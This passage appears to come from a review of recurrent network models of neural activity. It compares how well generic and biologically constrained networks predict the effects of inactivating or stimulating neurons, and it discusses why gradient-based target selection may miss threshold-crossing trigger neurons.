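| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
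| Without sparse connections between areas | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The generic network scored best on undisturbed activity but was among the worst under perturbation. When the team inactivated B, the generic network responded in every trial, although the true response rate changed by at most 3 percentage points. Across all perturbations, its average error in predicting the change in response rate was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network.

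Fixed signs and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. In these experiments, as in many real ones, the experimenter inactivates an area by driving its inhibitory neurons. In a generic network, the unit matched to an inhibitory neuron may excite its targets, so driving it would excite the area instead of inactivating it. Neither spikes nor sparse connections made a significant difference. The figure for sparse connections was 1.37, but it varied greatly between training runs.

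The advantage was much smaller in real animals. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted networks of 1,500 units to recordings from six cortical areas of mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. They used the networks to predict how inactivating each area at different times would change the probability of licking. The average error was 21 percentage points for the generic networks and 16 for the constrained ones (p = 0.014). The constrained networks were accurate for three areas but underestimated the effects of inactivating the other three.

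Even this comparison slightly favours the constrained networks. The team did not train on the inactivation trials, but they chose the strength of the simulated light so that their own model best matched the licking in those trials. This one adjustable number is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it could explain some of it, since the gap is only 5 points. Choosing the light strength using half of the areas and testing on the rest would remove the doubt.

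### The same activity from different wiring

Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, found the same weakness when the original was an artificial network. Zhang trained a network of 200 units on a delayed decision task, then trained several "twins" to reproduce the activity of each unit. The twins matched the original's activity and behaviour almost perfectly, but had very different connections. When Zhang applied the same pattern of stimulation to the original and a twin, their activity diverged drastically.

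A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that units 1 and 2 always have the same activity, $x$, and that unit 3 receives a total input of $x$ from them. Many pairs of weights fit this equally well:

| Weights from units 1 and 2 | Normal input to unit 3 | Change if unit 1 rises by 1 | Change if both rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | $x$ | +1 | +1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $x$ | +0.5 | +1 |
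| −1 and 2 | $x$ | −1 | +1 |

No amount of normal activity can reveal which row is correct, so the effect of stimulating unit 1 alone is unpredictable. Knowing that unit 1 is excitatory rules out the last row. Fixed signs helped Sourmpis and colleagues in the same way. Stimulating both units together has the same effect in every row, because it moves them as they normally move.

Zhang's results follow this pattern. The original network and its twins shared a simpler, low-rank set of connections that drove the task-relevant activity. Stimulation aligned with these connections had highly consistent effects in all the networks. A fitted network is therefore most reliable for predicting the effects of stimulating many units in a natural combination, and least reliable for identifying which single unit is the hub. The superhubs of Hadjiabadi and colleagues are single cells in fitted networks,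 so this ambiguity applies to them too.

Zhang also remarks, as part of the motivation for the study, that stimulating neurons chosen at random or for their selectivity in a task often has weak or counterintuitive effects. This is not one of the study's results, but it agrees with what Hawes and Nolan found when they compared neurons with similar activity.

### Letting the model choose the neurons

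Sourmpis and colleagues propose choosing targets by their gradients instead. If $Y$ is the total movement of the mouse's jaw in a trial and $u_i$ is the input to neuron $i$ at a given time, the gradient $dY/du_i$ is the change in movement per unit of extra input. For small perturbations, the effects simply add up:

$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_i \frac{dY}{du_i}\,\Delta u_i$$

If two neurons have gradients of 0.4 and −0.1, an extra input of 0.1 to both should change the movement by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Researchers can calculate the gradients of all the units in a model at once, whereas measuring them in an animal would take dozens of trials for each group of neurons and each moment.

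In the fitted network, the team picked the 20 units with the highest gradients in each 100-millisecond window and stimulated them, which made the jaw move more. Stimulating the 20 units with the lowest gradients made it move less.

They also simulated an experiment in which the model has to choose the target neurons during the trial. The procedure records activity until 100 milliseconds before the decision, finds the most similar trial in a large bank of simulated ones, and looks up the neurons with the highest gradients in that trial. It immediately stimulates those neurons. This again increased the movement, and reversing the sign of the gradients reduced it.

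The team ran these tests on a network fitted to the mouse data rather than on live mice, and assumed that the model used to choose the targets was a good fit. The simulation therefore shows that the procedure works if the model is right, but Zhang's twins give reason to doubt that assumption. One could test it in mice by comparing high-gradient neurons with equally active neurons whose gradients are near zero.

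Gradients can also miss units that trigger a change of state, because they measure the effect of a very small change in input, and a trigger may not respond to one. The kick neurons of Torre and colleagues are far below their threshold before a switch, so a little more input leaves their output unchanged. Their gradient is then zero, and the method would rank them among the least influential units in the network. Spiking models replace the true gradient with a smoother substitute, but this helps only when a neuron is already close to its threshold. To find such triggers in a fitted network, an experimenter would also have to test large changes in input.
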